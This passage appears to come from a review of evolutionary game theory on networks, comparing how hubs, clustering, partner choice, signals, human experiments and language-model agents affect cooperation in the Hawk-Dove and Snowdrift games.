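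*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* adds such a cost to the model by charging players for every game they play, so hubs are charged the most. In the Snowdrift game, scale-free networks had more cooperators than random networks with equal degrees only when this charge was near zero or negative. An intermediate charge cancelled the advantage.

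This matters for the Hawk-Dove game because its original payoffs, in the same units, are 1 − r lower per game than the Snowdrift payoffs. At r = 0.5, the dove hub among 50 hawks earns 0 instead of 25, and a hawk hub among 50 hawks loses 25. With summed payoffs, the two forms of the game can therefore give different results on a scale-free network.

In 2009, Luthi and colleagues proposed a third way of adding up payoffs to avoid this problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its results somewhat resembled those from ordinary totals, but with less cooperation, especially on scale-free networks. Part of the hubs' reported benefit may therefore come from the choice of baseline.

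### Triangles around hubs

In *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008) built scale-free networks with the same degree distribution but different numbers of triangles, to find out what clustering adds. Each new player made three links. The first went to an existing player in the usual way. Each of the other two went, with an adjustable probability, to a neighbour of that player, which closed a triangle. The networks had 5,000 players and clustering coefficients from 0 to 0.65.

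The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, not Hawk-Dove. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Players added up their payoffs and used the replicator rule to update their strategies.

With a clustering coefficient of 0.65, nearly everyone cooperated until b reached 2, whereas without clustering, cooperation declined steadily from b = 1. Above b = 2, clustering became a disadvantage, and cooperation had fallen to 5% by b = 2.4 on the most clustered network, compared with b = 2.8 on the unclustered one.

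Assenza and colleagues attribute both halves of this result to the players with few links. On the clustered networks, many of these players are linked to a hub and to one another, so if the hub defects, they still earn something from their other links and don't immediately defect too. Defectors took over the less connected players first and the hubs last on the unclustered networks, but on the clustered ones they spread through players of all degrees at about the same time, and cooperation collapsed suddenly.

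At b = 2, these payoffs match those of the Hawk-Dove game at r = 1, the worst case for doves. Below r = 1, hawks gain less from doves and doves gain more from hawks. Doves might therefore do well on clustered scale-free networks even at high r, where clustering on the 8-neighbour lattice eliminates them. But clustering has affected different games differently, so testing this requires simulating the Hawk-Dove game itself.

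### A network of real co-authors

Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini ran the Hawk-Dove game on a real social network in 2007. Its 942 members were scientists working on genetic programming, a method for evolving computer programs, and co-authors were linked. Half the players started as doves. The researchers used the replicator rule with a form of summed payoffs, and ran each combination of T and S 50 times for 16,000 steps.

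Doves were common across much of the Hawk-Dove range and held most of the best-connected positions. Within each closely knit community, most players used the same strategy, although doves and hawks were slightly more mixed than cooperators and defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

They also tested whether this state would last. After the population had settled, they picked a well-connected player with the majority strategy and switched its strategy, along with that of every neighbour that shared it. At T = 1.6 and S = 0.1, cooperation easily returned to its earlier level.

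Luthi and colleagues conclude that social networks favour cooperation because they have clustering and tight communities. Their simulations can't separate the effect of these features from that of hubs, because the network also has hubs and they didn't compare it with one that had the same degrees but fewer triangles. In 2009, Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi summarised further results on real and artificial social networks, where doves again did well, though less so than on scale-free networks.

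### Players who choose their partners

All these networks stay fixed, but people can leave a partner who treats them badly. The 2009 model of Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi lets players do the same. It starts with 1,000 players, half of them doves, on a random graph where each has ten neighbours on average. On its turn, a player considers replacing a neighbour with probability q, and otherwise reconsiders its strategy under a replicator-type rule.

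1. Each player has a level of trust in each neighbour, between 0 and 1 and starting at 0.5. Trust rises when the neighbour plays dove and falls when it plays hawk. With ten neighbours and r = 1/3, it changes by 0.025 each time for a dove and by 0.1 for a hawk.
2. The lower a player's average trust, the more likely it is to try to drop someone, usually a neighbour it trusts little.
3. The neighbour can refuse, and by their description it is more likely to do so if it trusts the player.
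4. If the link breaks, a trusted neighbour introduces the player to one of its own trusted neighbours. If those two are already linked, the search moves one step further out, and if that fails too, the player gets a random partner.

Doves took over completely across almost the whole Hawk-Dove range, even at q = 0.2. At r = 1/3, every player became a dove, compared with two thirds in a mixed population. The same happened at r = 0.6, where a mixed population would have 40% doves. Doves could usually take over even if only 1% of players started as doves.

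A test of the result turned the best-connected 30% of doves into hawks all at once. At r = 0.6, doves recovered fully in every run. At r = 0.9 and q = 0.2, half the runs ended with only hawks. When players reconsidered their links more often, however, doves recovered even after falling below 10%.

The clustering coefficient rose well above the random graph's 0.01 as the players rearranged their links. Tomassini and colleagues describe tightly linked groups of doves that seem to have formed as protection against hawks. But meeting new partners through neighbours creates triangles whatever the players' strategies, and degrees also became more unequal at the same time. The model would have to be run with new partners chosen at random to show whether doves need the triangles or only the freedom to leave a partner.

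Changing partners isn't enough without that choice. In their 2024 study of small-world networks, Pereira and colleagues also simulated networks whose links change at random faster than players' strategies do. Players then meet so many others that the result approaches that of a mixed population. Results for the Snowdrift game on small-world networks also moved towards those of a mixed population as rewiring and the number of neighbours increased. In the 2009 model, by contrast, players tend to keep doves as neighbours and drop hawks.

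### Experiments with people

Unlike the players in these simulations, people can plan ahead and punish one another. Berninghaus, Schosser and Vogt (2013), in *Equilibrium Selection under Limited Control*, tested 162 students in Karlsruhe in groups of six. Over 50 rounds, the students chose whom to link to and whether to play hawk or dove, and they had to play the same action against everyone they were linked to.

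Two hawks who met earned 20 points each, and two doves earned 60 each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 80 and the dove 40. Subtracting 20 and dividing by 40 turns these payoffs into the Hawk-Dove game with r = 0.5. Whoever made a link lost 50 points, so only links to doves brought a net gain.

If the game were played only once, at least three of the six players would be hawks at equilibrium. The group would earn the most with one hawk or none. Each version of the experiment had nine groups.

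| Version | Average number of hawks | Share of doves |
|---|---|---|
| Links and actions free in every round | 2.05 | 66% |
| Links free, actions fixed for four rounds in five | 2.11 | 65% |
| Actions free, links fixed for four rounds in five | 2.51 | 58% |

All three versions produced more doves than one-off play would, but the version with fixed links had significantly fewer than the other two. This agrees with the 2009 model, in which the freedom to drop hawks helps doves, though the reason here may instead be the threat of retaliation. In the first version, the number of hawks jumped from about 2 to 3.1 in the final round, when nobody could retaliate any more. Berninghaus and colleagues had shown mathematically that the threat of playing hawk and cutting all links can keep players cooperative until near the end.

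The students didn't avoid hawks consistently. In the first version, they made 35% of the possible links between two hawks, although such links always lost money overall. They made only 67% of the possible links between two doves.

The experiment provides little evidence about clustering because most people were linked to most others. Groups of six made about 11 of the 15 possible links.

Berninghaus and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2012. In one, by Berninghaus and others, people could change their links and actions continuously, and they played dove more often than one-shot theory predicts. In the other, by Tsvetkova and Buskens, both people had to agree to a link, and some took turns playing hawk so that everyone earned the same.

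### Signals and language-model agents

Signals give players another way to treat partners differently. In the model in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026), each player sends one of 100 signals, most of which reduce the sender's payoff, and inherits a list of the signals that prompt it to cooperate. A signal has no fixed meaning. It spreads while it attracts cooperation and declines once too many defectors use it.

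Abolhasani and colleagues used Snowdrift payoffs that correspond to r = 2/3. Mutual cooperation was more common and mutual defection rarer on a 40 by 40 lattice than in a mixed population. They contrast this with Hauert and Doebeli's finding that a lattice often reduces cooperation in the same game. Abolhasani and colleagues suggest that neighbours come to share the same responses to local signals, which makes cooperators at the edge of a group harder to exploit.

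However, they didn't run the lattice without signals, and their model differs from Hauert and Doebeli's in other ways. A player's successor copies the player itself or one of its four neighbours, with odds that rise exponentially with total payoff. Players also play four games per generation on the lattice but only one in the mixed population, so payoffs influence copying more strongly on the lattice. These choices could explain some of the reversal. Clustering does not contribute to it, because a 4-neighbour lattice has no triangles.

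*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) replaced the fixed rules with a language model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each of 50 agents had one of 16 personality descriptions and chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. It had access to their past moves and to how cooperative its neighbours had been overall. The Snowdrift game, again with r = 2/3, lasted 20 rounds.

| Network | Cooperation rate in Snowdrift | Clustering coefficient |
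|---|---|---|
| Regular, 4 neighbours each | 0.568 | 0.090 |
| Small-world, p = 0.1 | 0.480 | 0.343 |
| Small-world, p = 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.138 |
| Scale-free | 0.503 | 0.261 |

The regular network had the most cooperation and, by Qiu's measurements, the fewest triangles of the four. Yet Qiu speculates that its high clustering helps stable groups of cooperators to form, and didn't vary clustering separately to test this. A ring in which everyone is linked to the four nearest players would have a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and an average distance of about 6.6 steps. Qiu reports 0.09 and 3.0, which suggests that the regular network was a random network in which every player had the same number of links.

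The ranking also changed with the language model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents running on Google's Gemma 3 cooperated most on the scale-free network. When Qiu stopped telling the Llama agents how their neighbours had behaved overall, cooperation in that game fell to between 0.23 and 0.25 on every network. The differences between networks therefore seem to depend on what the agents know about their neighbours' behaviour.
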